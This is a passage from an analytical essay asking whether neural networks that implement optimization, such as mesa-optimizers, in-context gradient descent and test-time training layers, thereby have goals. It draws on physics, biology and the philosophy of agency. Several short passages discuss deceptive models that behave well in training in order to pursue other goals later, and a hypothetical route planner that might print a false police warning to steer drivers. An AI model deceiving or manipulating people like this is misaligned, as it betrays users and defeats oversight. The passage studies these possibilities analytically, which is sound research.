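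Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could recover the true reward of the expert, here whoever wrote the training text, even from complete knowledge of the expert's policy, because many different rewards lead to the same behavior. They prove that if the model is close to the expert, the extracted reward will rank pairs of responses roughly as the true one does. The proof assumes that the expert was optimally pursuing a single reward with a bonus for randomness. That may be a fair idealization of a set of worked solutions to math problems, but it is hard to believe of text from the internet.

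On a benchmark of paired responses, the extracted reward was higher for the better response 70.2% of the time, about as often as with the best of four purpose-trained reward models. Training a math model on its own extracted reward raised its average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. These results show that likely responses are often good ones, at least for a model trained on good text, but not that the model was trying to earn the reward before anyone trained it to.

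Li and colleagues also ask whether one could repeat the procedure by extracting a new reward from the improved model and training on that. They answer that this would achieve nothing, because the improved model would already be optimal for the new reward. Any model is likewise optimal for the reward extracted from it, once we include the right bonus for randomness.

Without the bonus, maximizing the reward would not reproduce the original model's behavior. Suppose a model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If its goal were to maximize log probability, it would always write the first, but it writes one of the others half of the time. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when developers train a model to maximize log probability in open-ended writing. It shows that the best policy for a single step is always to pick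 the most likely token, and it found that training pushed models toward formulaic, less varied text. For one model, scores rose on most writing benchmarks but fell from 85.8 to 84.7 on a test of creative continuation. So a model that acquires the goal of writing probable text behaves differently from one that only assigns probabilities to text.

Blondel and colleagues address planning more directly. An energy-based model scores complete responses and chooses among them with probability proportional to exp(R), so it takes the whole response into account from the start. A language model chooses one token at a time. They prove that every model of either kind corresponds exactly to one of the other kind with the same probabilities for all responses. To convert a whole-response reward into scores for single tokens, one works backward from the end:

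score of a token = its immediate reward + value of the position it leads to,

where the value of a position is the logarithm of the sum of exp(score) over all possible next tokens.

Suppose responses consist of two letters, and exp(R) is 4 for aa, 4 for ab, 1 for ba and 11 for bb. The value of starting with a is log(4 + 4) = log 8, and the value of starting with b is log(1 + 11) = log 12, so the model should start with b 12/20 = 60% of the time. The probability of the first letter therefore depends on everything that could follow it.

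But a model could also get the 60% by counting how many texts in its training data begin with b. The conversion even lets us describe the same model as completely short-sighted. Adding the same number to all the scores at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can use log probabilities as the scores. The probabilities at each position add to 1, so the value of every position is log 1 = 0. The model immediately receives a reward of log 0.6 for starting with b, and nothing that follows adds to the score. Both descriptions fit every response the model will write.

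The theorem refutes the argument that a system which produces one token at a time cannot, in principle, behave as if it had considered the whole response. But it concerns arbitrary functions, not what a particular network computes. Realistic models cannot do the backward calculation exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of ten tokens. A network that seems to look ahead must be using an approximation or shortcut, and only evidence about its internals could show whether that involves planning.

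### Least action and natural selection

Physicists have known of a similar equivalence for centuries. Suppose a 1-kilogram ball is thrown straight up and returns to the thrower's hand after two seconds. Newton's law determines its path moment by moment from its current position and speed. The principle of least action picks out the same path by comparing the action of whole paths, which is the ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over time.

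Each value of a gives a different path for the ball, with a height of a × t(2 − t) meters after t seconds. If gravity is 10 meters per second squared, the action is (4a² − 40a)/3, which is −32 for a = 4, about −33.3 for a = 5, and −32 again for a = 6. The ball takes the path with the least action, a = 5, and rises 5 meters, as Newton's law also predicts.

The ball does not compare paths, and hardly anybody thinks it wants a small action. "Least" is also inaccurate in general. If a weight on a spring is followed for longer than half a cycle, its real path has a stationary action, meaning that tiny changes to the path barely change the action, but some other paths have less action.

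The principle still has content, because one short formula for the action covers a great many systems. By contrast, we can construct a trivial objective for any system whose speed at each moment is some function f of its state. This objective is the squared difference between the speed along a path and the speed that f prescribes, added up over time. The total is zero if the path follows f and positive otherwise, so every such system minimizes it. Like the test environment for the doorbell, this objective contains a copy of the behavior it is supposed to explain. The action is a much better objective, but it gives the ball no more of a goal. So describing a system as optimizing something can be informative without supporting premise 3.

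Biologists disagree about what the description means. The biologist Alan Grafen has developed formal links between the equations for changes in gene frequencies and an optimization problem in which organisms maximize their fitness, roughly their expected contribution to later generations. Among other things, he proved that if every organism in a population does as well as it possibly could, selection has nothing to act on. Biologists who study behavior often assume that animals act as if to maximize fitness, and Grafen wanted to justify this practice.

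In 2014, the philosophers Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte objected that the links don't quite justify it, because they hold even when genetic and developmental constraints prevent organisms from becoming well adapted. The gene for sickle-cell disease shows how this can happen. In regions with malaria, people with one copy do best because it protects them. Suppose their fitness is 1, while people with no copies have a fitness of 0.8 and people with two copies have a fitness of 0. Under random mating, the gene settles at a frequency of 1/6, which maximizes the population's average fitness at about 0.83. But one newborn in 36 has two copies and a fitness of zero, so selection has not made every organism as fit as it could be.

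Even average fitness can fall if an organism's fitness depends on what others do. A plant that grows taller to shade its neighbors may spread until all the plants are tall, none gets more light than before, and all of them have put resources into growing stems. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha argues that treating an organism as an agent requires a unity of purpose: its traits must have evolved to serve the same overall goal. Organisms can fail this condition, for instance when some genes spread at the expense of the rest of the genome. Calling an organism an agent is therefore more useful than it would be if every organism qualified, because biologists can check the claim and sometimes reject it.

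### Does simplicity help?

One reply to the triviality objection is that a good objective must be simpler than the behavior it explains. This requirement excludes the test environment for the doorbell and the disobedience measure, since both contain the whole behavior. By this standard, the chess program's scoring rule is a good objective because it takes a few lines, whereas a table of the program's moves in every position would have more than 10⁴⁰ entries.

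Requiring the loss to be simple makes the description testable, as the sequence 1, 5, 2 shows. Suppose we allow only one fixed parabolic loss, instead of a new loss at each step, and keep the learning rate of 1. The parabola (7/8)(w − 23/7)² has a slope of −4 at w = 1 and 3 at w = 5, so gradient descent goes from 1 to 5 and then to 2. Its slope at 2 is −2.25, so the next number must be 4.25, and later numbers must approach 23/7, or about 3.29. If the next number is 17, this account is wrong. The first three numbers don't test the parabola because it was fitted to them, but a long sequence that continued to follow it would be good evidence for it.

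So far we have assumed that the sequence comes from gradient descent, but gradient ascent on the same parabola turned upside down produces the same numbers. We can describe the system as efficiently seeking a low value of L or, just as simply, as seeking a high value of L and always stepping the wrong way.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this problem precise in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) by splitting an explanation of behavior into a reward and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, and it includes all the system's reasoning errors. A reward and planner together explain a policy if the planner produces that policy from the reward.

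Many pairs explain the moves of the chess program that keeps guarding its queen in the variant where losing all one's pieces wins:

- It wants to keep its pieces and reasons well.
- It wants to lose its pieces, and its planner does the opposite of what would help.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these moves whatever the reward.
- It wants to make exactly these moves, and its planner is perfectly rational.

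Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce something. Adding a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to a program for any pair gives a program for the policy, so no pair's program can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The third and fourth explanations consist of little more than that program. Suppose the policy takes 10,000 bits and the added instructions take 50 in each case. The simplest pair then takes at least 9,950 bits and the pair that attributes no goal takes at most 10,050, so simplicity can favor a sensible explanation by at most 100 bits.

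The policy has a short program because it searches for good scores, but this doesn't help either, since the fourth explanation can include that short program in its reward. If we judge the reward alone and ignore the planner, the simplest reward is zero everywhere, which gives the system no goals. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of human behavior is probably longer than the empty ones, because it contains extra information, such as which of our actions are mistakes.

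The practical importance of their theorem is debatable. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and nobody can compute it in general, so a difference of a few bits means little either way. Requiring simplicity also still helps us reject objectives that merely copy behavior, as long as we hold the planner fixed. The theorem shows that we need something besides simplicity to choose the planner. With people, we rely on a shared understanding of human error, for example when we take regret as a sign that somebody made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions and argue that we need them.

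With a machine, we can try to learn about the planner by changing it. If we let the chess program search more moves ahead, it will probably guard its queen even better. That seems to count against the idea that it wants to lose the queen and reasons badly. But someone could always reply that its reasoning has become more thoroughly backward. To reject this reply, we have to assume that better search helps a system get what it wants. That assumption is reasonable, but it is about what wanting is, and we can't justify it just by preferring simpler explanations.

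## What makes a computation an optimizer

According to premise 2, whatever is equivalent to optimizing L optimizes L. If "equivalent" only means that a system's behavior gets the best possible score on L, then even a doorbell is an optimizer, because there is some L on which its behavior scores best. People who want a more useful concept have added conditions, some on what happens inside the system and others on how it responds when somebody interferes with it.

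### A bottle cap and a liver

On one simple definition, a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Filan, 2018) gives two counterexamples. A bottle cap makes water much more likely to stay in the bottle, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water there. Filan did not find this example decisive, because a definition could exclude anything that is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. The second example, a liver, is harder to exclude because it is complicated. Its owner's bank balance would be much lower without it, but it would be odd to say that the liver is optimizing the balance.

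The definition also misses some real optimizers, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a chess program is playing a match, and an equally good program will take over if the first one crashes. The chance of winning would be the same without the first program, but that program still optimizes its moves.

Filan concluded that a definition of an optimizer should refer to the algorithm inside the system. Gradient ascent, for instance, counts as optimization because we can tell from the algorithm that each iteration improves the objective a little. Such a definition would let us recognize an optimizer from its code before running it, but in a later review of the post, Filan knew of no definition that did this. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, lists this as one of the group's core problems.

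### Search with an explicit score

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) also defines an optimizer by its internal structure. By this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that meets this definition. The term describes the algorithm that the network as a whole runs, not a smaller agent hidden inside it.

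The bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition because it does not search through anything. Its designer searched among possible ways of closing a bottle. Image classifiers usually are not optimizers either, because training optimized them for accuracy but they do not compare candidates themselves. The chess program clearly is one, because it compares moves by an explicit scoring rule. Hubinger and colleagues also mention TreeQN, a neural network designed to search through possible future states. They thought that training might produce something similar in a network without a built-in search.

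Hubinger and colleagues use their definition to reply to the triviality objection. They accept that any system, even a brick, arguably has an objective that somebody could infer from its behavior. For the bottle cap, that objective might assign 1 to doing what the cap does and 0 to anything else. But an objective counts as an inner objective only if the system uses it to select its output.

They write that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to tell whether a given model is one. In a footnote, they add that they assume a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. They also use "goal", in quotation marks, for whatever a system optimizes. This makes premise 3 true by definition, but they don't argue that people usually mean this by the word.

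### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues gave several reasons to expect mesa-optimizers, and the most developed concerns variety. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training can use its bits to tune the model's response to each kind of situation, or to build a model that does part of the selecting itself when it runs. Suppose that training has P bits to spend, that there are N kinds of situation which each need a different policy, and that a model able to contribute x bits at run time costs f(x) bits to build. Each situation then gets a total of

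(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose training can supply P = 1,000 bits of optimization, and building a model that supplies x bits of its own in each situation takes f(x) = x² of them. With two kinds of situation, the best x is 1, so training does nearly all the optimization in advance. With 60 kinds, advance tuning alone would give each only about 17 bits. The best x is then 30, and although building the model takes 900 of the 1,000 bits, each situation gets about 32.

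Another reason is that a search can be a short description of complicated behavior. A list of all the turns in one very long maze is longer than a program that can solve any maze. If training favors simple models, it might therefore find the general program even when it uses only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a model trained to predict people may need something like human judgment, and could then use the same computation to make its own choices.

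The same paper also gives reasons why training might not produce an optimizer. A model can play tic-tac-toe with simple rules instead of search. Search takes time when the model runs, so a limit on computation favors rules that training has worked out in advance. Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, and may never reach a search algorithm if a partial one doesn't improve performance. The paper conjectures that the smallest circuit able to solve a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

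The argument from variety only partly fits the regression experiments. The networks had to work out a new rule for each prompt, but that doesn't require search. The pocket calculator handles every new list of points with one formula. Variety is therefore a good reason to expect a lot of computation at run time, but a weaker reason to expect that computation to compare candidates. The best support for expecting search comes from board games such as chess and Go, where the strongest programs of the time relied on hand-written search.

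### A missile that follows a formula

Demski (2019) objected in *Selection vs Control* that this definition covers only one of two things that people call optimization. In selection, a process can produce any candidate, evaluate it and try another, and only the final choice matters. In control, the process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer by its sensor readings as it flies, and every turn affects what it can still reach.

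Many systems both select and control. A chess program selects among imagined continuations to control a game in which it cannot take back a move. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without selecting anything. Demski compares plants to very complex thermostats because they achieve complicated results in varied surroundings, though no part of the plant seems to represent a target.

The missile is the hard case for Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. Suppose its computer keeps a model of where the target is and calculates the steering from a formula. (Demski was not sure whether real missiles work this way.) The missile then represents both its surroundings and what it has to hit, but it is not an optimizer under the definition because it never compares candidate paths. If only optimizers have goals, the missile has none, though someone near the target would probably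 say it does.

We could drop the requirement of search, but then the thermostat would count as an optimizer, and perhaps much simpler devices would too. Demski does not propose a single correct boundary, and even considers whether selection and control are two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system. For example, we might ask how well a chess program controls the game when it plays against a person, and how well it selects when we inspect its search tree.

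Gradient descent is ordinarily a clear case of selection, but a single step of it is not. On the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), one step from a weight of 0 uses the slope of the loss there to output 0.8. This lowers the loss from 6.5 to 1.7, but the step doesn't compute either value or check whether 0.8 is better than 0. A stack of attention layers continues to 1.2 and 1.4. Producing this series of improving candidates is something like a search, but the layers don't compute a loss to score any of them.

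### Recovering from interference

Optimization can also be defined by a system's behavior rather than its algorithm. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting states, its basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way.

The main example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², starting from x = 1 with a learning rate of 0.001. The first step takes x to 1.004, and later steps approach 1.414. If somebody overwrites x with 3 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 2.916, and later steps bring it back toward 1.414. Most programs would crash or return a wrong result after such interference. But this program recovers from a smaller range of values than Flint suggests. Overwriting x with −1 leads it to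 −1.414, and overwriting x with 100 makes it overshoot by more at every step.

The bottle cap fails this test because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A tree passes because it grows back after somebody cuts off a branch. A ball in a valley barely passes, since it rolls back down after a push but a small fence stops it. A robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the fence, so Flint counts the ball and robot together as a stronger optimizing system than the ball alone.

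Flint also rejects the question of which part of a system does the optimizing. A person trying to earn money is part of an optimizing system that needs the person's liver, but calling the liver the optimizer would be like calling the fuel pump the part of a car that does the driving. This view makes premise 2 harder to defend, because that premise concerns a network, or even one layer, by itself.

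If we change one of the averages halfway through the calculator's work, the answer will be wrong and stay wrong. Flint's test therefore counts finding the line by gradient descent as optimizing but excludes calculating it directly, even though the direct calculation gives the better answer.

A stack of hand-written attention layers is an intermediate case. If each layer takes one gradient step on our two pairs, the prediction for an input of 3 approaches 4.8 as the number of layers grows. If we add 3 to the prediction after the first layer, the later layers still add the same amounts as before, because they compute their corrections from the errors stored at the example positions, which we have not changed. The prediction then approaches 7.8. The stack returns to 4.8 only if we also change the stored errors, so that they and the prediction all match some other line. Flint's program runs the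 same kind of algorithm, but it stores its current estimate in one place and recovers from almost any modest change to it.

Flint also considers whether a system is retargetable, meaning that a tiny change would give it a different target and leave it as robust as before. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells, perhaps by reversing a sign in its code, would make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley. No comparably small change would make a ball without a robot roll somewhere else. A tree is in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require a change to the DNA in all of its cells.

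### Whether the squared error is represented

Retargetability was also central to the 2022 forum debate about *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. One participant quoted the definition from Hubinger and colleagues and argued that the trained transformers met it because they used gradient descent to lower the squared error. The participant saw no reason to withhold the word "optimizer" just because this objective has nothing to do with consequences in the world, since the same is true of the training process, which everybody calls an optimizer.

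Nostalgebraist replied that the definition requires an explicitly represented objective, which these networks do not contain. One program can compute the slope of any function it is given, while another computes a single fixed function that happens to be the slope of something. The transformers are like the second program. They have no general procedure for finding slopes, so they could not be given a different loss. They perform "gradient descent on squared error" as a single operation, not gradient descent with squared error plugged in. Nostalgebraist argued that unless an optimizer must be able to work on a different objective, the term "optimizer" is open to the triviality objection.

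The hand-written layer supports this. To lower the sum of the absolute errors instead of the squared errors, the layer would have to compute the sign of each error, because the slope of an absolute error depends only on its sign. Linear attention only multiplies and adds, so no setting of its weights can compute a sign, and we would have to build a different layer.

The chess program can be retargeted by changing its scoring rule. If we alter the value of a queen, the same search optimizes an objective that its programmers may never have tried. Changing the prompt retargets the layer in a weaker sense. L is the error on the examples, so new examples give a new L, which the layer lowers just as well. A pocket calculator is also retargetable in this weaker sense, because we can enter new data.

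The forum post accepted that an optimizer should be retargetable but asked what would count as retargeting. Suppose a transformer could switch among three losses depending on the prompt. On our two pairs, the line through the origin with the smallest total absolute error predicts 4.5 for an input of 3, the line with the smallest squared error predicts 4.8, and the line with the smallest maximum error predicts 5. Would a circuit that can give any of these answers be an optimizer? What if switching required changing a weight instead of the prompt? If it required changing many weights, at what point would we have built a new circuit instead of retargeting the old one? The post suggested that there might be no clear cutoff, as with most definitions in the field.

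Whether the losses share the same machinery probably matters more than how many there are. A box of three pocket calculators, with a switch to choose between them, would give all three answers, but it would be no more of an optimizer than each calculator is. We would learn more by supplying a fourth loss that played no part in designing or training the system. If a small change makes the system lower that loss too, something inside it must be able to search for a good candidate whatever the score is. The change has to be small because, with enough new weights, any network can become any other network of the same shape. In the chess program, the change is to a handful of piece values.

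### Layers that optimize by design

It is hard to tell whether an ordinary transformer has an inner objective, but the designers of some newer networks built one in. A test-time training layer contains a small inner model whose weights change as the network processes its input. In the most common version, the layer computes a key, a value and a query for each token, as attention does. It then takes a gradient step that brings the inner model's output for the key closer to the value, and applies the updated model to the query. The usual explanation is that the inner model is a memory that stores which value belongs to which key and looks up the answer to each query.

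In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by reversing the sign of the inner step, so that the layers performed gradient ascent and increased the inner loss. With no other changes, they retrained a language model, an image classifier, and a model that draws a scene from a new viewpoint, each from scratch.

| Version | Language model (perplexity, lower is better) | New viewpoints (signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, higher is better) | Image classifier (accuracy) |
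|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with gradient descent | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys used in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |
| Simplified to linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

The models did about as well when their inner loops raised the loss instead of lowering it. Replacing the query with the key also made little difference, which would be surprising if the models used the query to look something up. When Liu and colleagues let trained models take extra inner steps on each input, the inner loss usually fell further, but the models became worse at their tasks.

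Their explanation starts from the last layer of the inner model. Let φ(x) be what the earlier layers of the inner model compute from x, and let W be the weights of its last layer, so that its output is φ(x)W. After one gradient step on a key k, the output for a query q is

φ(q)W + (φ(q) · φ(k)) g,

where g is the error signal, as defined earlier for a step of gradient descent. Dai and colleagues used the same identity to read attention as a weight update, and here it turns a weight update into linear attention with g as the value. If the step also changes the earlier layers, φ(q) comes from the new version of them and φ(k) from the old one. Each further token adds another term.

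The language model in these experiments uses a loss whose slope is minus the value, the same loss from which *MesaNet* derived linear attention. With our two pairs as keys and values and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent again moves a single inner weight from 0 to 0.8, and the output for a query of 3 is 2.4. Gradient ascent would give −2.4 with the same values. But the values come from a table of trained weights, and if retraining changes them to −2 and −3, gradient ascent also gives 2.4. The total inner loss falls from 0 to −6.4 in the original layer and rises from 0 to 6.4 in the retrained one, although both layers have the same output.

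The formula holds for any loss, because g can be whatever the slope is. It is therefore another case of equivalence by rewriting, and doesn't by itself show that there is no memory. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses closely related algebra to support the opposite description. It presents the training of linear attention as two levels of optimization, in which the outer level adjusts the tables for keys, values and queries, and the inner level adjusts a memory.

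Liu and colleagues have better evidence, which they got by simplifying the layers step by step. They first stopped updating all but the last layer of the inner model, which improved the language model's perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. They then removed the remaining refinements, including the inner model's hidden layers and the momentum in its optimizer. This reduced the layers to linear attention, with a perplexity of 16.80. Designers had added most of these components to make the inner optimization work better, but removing them made the language model only slightly worse.

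The result for extra steps is weaker evidence because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model run with a different number of inner steps than it was trained with is no longer the model that was trained. We would therefore expect it to do worse whether or not the layer is a memory. By contrast, *GradMem* (2026) describes a system that writes a text into a small memory by gradient descent on the whole model's error in reconstructing the text. In a test of looking up values by their keys, this system did about as well as a test-time training layer after one step, and did best overall with additional steps. Its loss measures something close to what the memory is for, so lowering it is more likely to help.

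### What happens when the sign matters

Hu (2026) showed in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* that the equal scores after retraining can prove little. For losses like the one in the example, Hu proved that every layer with gradient ascent has a counterpart with gradient descent that gives the same outputs. The counterpart starts with the opposite sign in its last layer of inner weights, and the network reads its output with the opposite sign. Because the two networks compute the same thing, they perform equally well whether or not they use a memory.

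The squared error does not allow this exchange. Suppose the key 1 repeatedly comes with the value 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. Gradient descent takes the inner weight from 0 to 0.2, 0.38 and 0.54, approaching 2. Gradient ascent takes it to −0.2, −0.42 and −0.66, moving away from 2 faster and faster. Changing the value to −2 reverses these signs but doesn't stop the growth, because each ascent step adds to the old prediction instead of correcting it. Hu trained a small classifier with a squared-error inner loss three times each way, and its accuracy averaged 79.5% with descent and 70.4% with ascent. So the direction made a difference even after retraining, though the classifier could still learn with ascent.

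Hu also reversed the sign in finished language models, which use a version of the squared error, without retraining them. On the text of *War and Peace*, the smaller model's perplexity rose from 12.77 to 2,596. Switching off the inner updates raised it only to 54, so the model depended heavily on its updates, but reversed updates were much worse than none. Removing the current prediction from the calculation of each update raised perplexity by only about 3%, so most of the updates' benefit did not seem to come from correcting old predictions.

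These experiments cover a limited range of systems. Liu and colleagues studied only layers that tie keys to values, not designs in which the inner loop lowers the loss of the whole network. Their theorems also require the last layer of the inner model to be linear. Hu found that the ascent option in the image classifier's code reverses only one of two inner updates, so the classifier result comes from a partial reversal.

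Even so, they suggest that we can test premise 2 by changing the objective and seeing whether the system achieves something different. We should leave the rest of the system as it is, because retraining can hide the effect of the change. To pass, the system has to become good at the new task. If we change the value of a queen from 9 to −9, for example, the chess program will look for ways to lose its queen as skillfully as it used to keep it. Damage alone isn't enough, because reversing the sign of the values in an ordinary attention layer would probably ruin a language model whether or not the layer was optimizing anything.

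The test-time training layers pass this test only when considered by themselves. When the sign changes, the inner loss goes up instead of down, as it should under the new objective. But the language model does not become good at anything new. It either stops working or, after retraining, predicts text about as well as before. We can therefore accept premise 2 for the layer, where the designers wrote the optimizer into the code, but still doubt that the network as a whole optimizes L, as the inference to goals requires.

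The test is harder to carry out on a transformer that has learned a gradient step in training. At least in the hand-written layer, the squared error is only implicit in the form of the step, and the layer has no separate part that we could change to give it a different loss.

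## When an inner objective is a goal about the world

Premise 3 is that whatever optimizes L has L as its goal. But a network that contains an optimizer may still lack a goal, because a goal is an outcome in the world and the optimizer's objective may score something else.

### Finding a better line or deleting a point

The best line through (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7) is y = 2.5x − 1, and its squared errors add up to 1.5. Deleting the third point would allow an error of 0, because the line y = x + 1 passes through the other two. A student who cared only about reporting a low error might be tempted to delete it. A program that fits lines by gradient descent won't, however long it runs, because it changes only the slope and intercept and leaves the data fixed.

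The regression loss in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* is not a goal about the world, because nothing that happens after the network gives its prediction can change the loss. The prediction may still have effects. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. A routine that fits past data makes this forecast only if the data support it. A system that chose forecasts for their effect on its own accuracy might make it because making it would cause the bank to fail. Only the second system has an objective over outcomes that its outputs affect.

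This difference came up in the 2022 forum debate about whether such transformers are optimizers. One participant agreed that they contain an optimization process, but argued that most of the worry about mesa-optimizers concerns "consequentialist" ones, which work out the real-world consequences of different outputs and grade the outputs accordingly. The participant considered most functions safe to optimize, and gave the example of (x² − 2)², which Flint's program minimizes to find the square root of 2.

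Another comment applied this to fears of deceptive models, which would behave well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. The regression experiments weaken one argument against these fears, which is that building an optimization algorithm into a network would rarely be efficient. But training may still favor optimizers that only fit their data over optimizers that aim to bring something about. A deceptive model would also need an objective that covers what happens after training, whereas L starts afresh with every prompt.

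An answer in the forum thread *how would a language model become goal directed* describes one way a model that only predicts text could come to reason about consequences. A predictor with limited time and memory must choose what to work on and what to store for later. It may predict better by comparing the likely results of these choices than by following fixed habits. If so, training will tend to select for making the comparison. At first, the consequences would all lie inside the network, as when storing a name now makes a later word easier to predict. The answer's writer expects such systems to become deceptive eventually, but considers this more speculative than the risk from training language models further to achieve results.

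### Four systems compared

We can ask the same four questions about a line-fitting routine, a thermostat, a route planner that only prints its routes, and a chess engine that plays its own moves.

| System | What does the objective score? | Does the system choose outputs for their effects? | Does it find new means when blocked? | Does the objective persist across episodes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
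| Line-fitting routine | Lines, given the data | No | No | Only its form, since new data give a new loss |
| Thermostat | Nothing explicitly, though its designers cared about room temperature | No, its designers did | No | Yes, until somebody turns the dial |
| Route planner | Routes on a map | No | Only for obstacles on the map | No, each request sets a new destination |
| Chess engine | Positions that its moves could lead to | Yes, within the game | Yes, among legal moves | The scoring rule does, but each game counts separately |

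The thermostat is the hardest of the four to classify. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* uses it to illustrate how beliefs and desires explain behavior. The thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will achieve this, and closes the switch. Unlike the line-fitting routine, it affects the quantity it responds to. McGregor and colleagues report that some authors therefore count thermostats as agents, while others hold that they merely behave like agents in some ways. But a thermostat can act only by switching the heater on or off. If somebody leaves a window open in winter, it keeps the heater on while the room stays cold, and if somebody holds a match to its sensor, it switches the heater off even if the room is cold.

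The route planner does search for means. If we mark a bridge as closed, it finds another way across the river. But it only reports the route. One participant in the forum discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* said that tools and agents both use an optimization process to find a plan, but an agent carries out the plan while a tool reports it to a person. Another participant objected that reporting is also a way of acting.

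The objection is right, but a better distinction is between scoring outputs and scoring the effects of producing them. Suppose the fastest route takes 20 minutes but has so many turns that half of all drivers get lost and need 50, so the average is 35. A simpler route takes everybody 25. A planner that scores the routes themselves prints the fastest one, while a planner that scores the effects of printing them prints the simpler one. Both planners only produce text, but the second has an objective about what drivers do. If it could also predict that drivers would follow a route more carefully after a false warning about police checks, it might print the warning.

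A system can also acquire a goal from its surroundings. If an engineer connects the ordinary planner to a self-driving car and reruns it every minute, the car will get around unexpected obstacles with no change to the planner's code. Something similar has happened to language models. The person who started the thread on goal-directed language models had struggled to see how a program that outputs text could act, but wrote in 2026 that it now seemed "blindingly obvious" how people can use language models as agents.

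The chess engine comes closest to having a goal of its own. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), traditional engines score positions using features that human grandmasters devised. AlphaZero, which that paper introduced, learned its scoring by playing against itself. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) points out that AlphaZero also has to construct future positions explicitly when it plans. So these engines choose a move for what it will lead to, and look for another attack when the opponent stops the first.

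Chess engines choose from a narrow set of means, though. According to the thread on language models, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that they reason about consequences, but thinks the danger lies in systems that could use anything in the world as a means. An ordinary engine also wouldn't lose one game on purpose to mislead its opponent in the next. If it moves pieces on a real board, its goal is about the world, but only about that board and only until the game ends.

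The line-fitting routine is a counterexample to premise 3 as stated. It can optimize L well even though L is not an outcome that its behavior is directed at. One could repair the premise by restricting it to systems that choose outputs for their predicted effects. Some philosophers would add a condition on how the system came to work as it does.

### Dretske's bird and the thermostat

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a system acts only if it has learned to. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out his theory in three conditions. An internal state must correlate with some feature of the system's surroundings, the system must learn to produce a certain output when it is in that state, and the correlation must be part of the reason it learns this.

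Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of its visual system correlates with red pellets. When the bird pecks at one and it tastes good, a connection forms between that state and pecking, and it forms because the state occurs when red pellets are there. The bend of a thermostat's metal strip likewise correlates with the temperature, but the strip controls the heater because an engineer knew about the correlation and wired it that way. Dretske would say that a drop in temperature triggers the heating, while the engineer's work structured the thermostat to respond that way.

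Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should have this special status, when evolution or a designer can set up the same connection. One reply is that without the learning condition we would have to count thermostats as agents, along with plants such as the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change color at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying by itself and adds that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew. This addition helps, but it makes the condition a matter of degree. A thermostat that learned by trial and error which of ten switches heats the room would seem to meet it.

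Butlin's own objection is that the theory is too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets all three conditions because it learned to output "panda" when its activations correlate with pictures of pandas, yet it is hard to see what goal it pursues. The transformers that learned regression also seem to meet the conditions, because their training linked states carrying information about the prompt to suitable predictions.

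### What hearts are for

Another tradition starts from biological function. According to the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is their function. The function sets a standard that the trait can fail to meet, so a heart that pumps badly is malfunctioning.

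Christopher Boorse's example of a leaking gas hose is a problem for any theory of this kind. The leak persists because the gas overcomes everyone who tries to repair it, so it exists because of its effects, but poisoning people is not its function. Nicholas Shea replies that only certain histories give something a function, mainly natural selection and learning from feedback. Both can build up complex adaptations that produce a result reliably in varied circumstances, and the leak has no such history.

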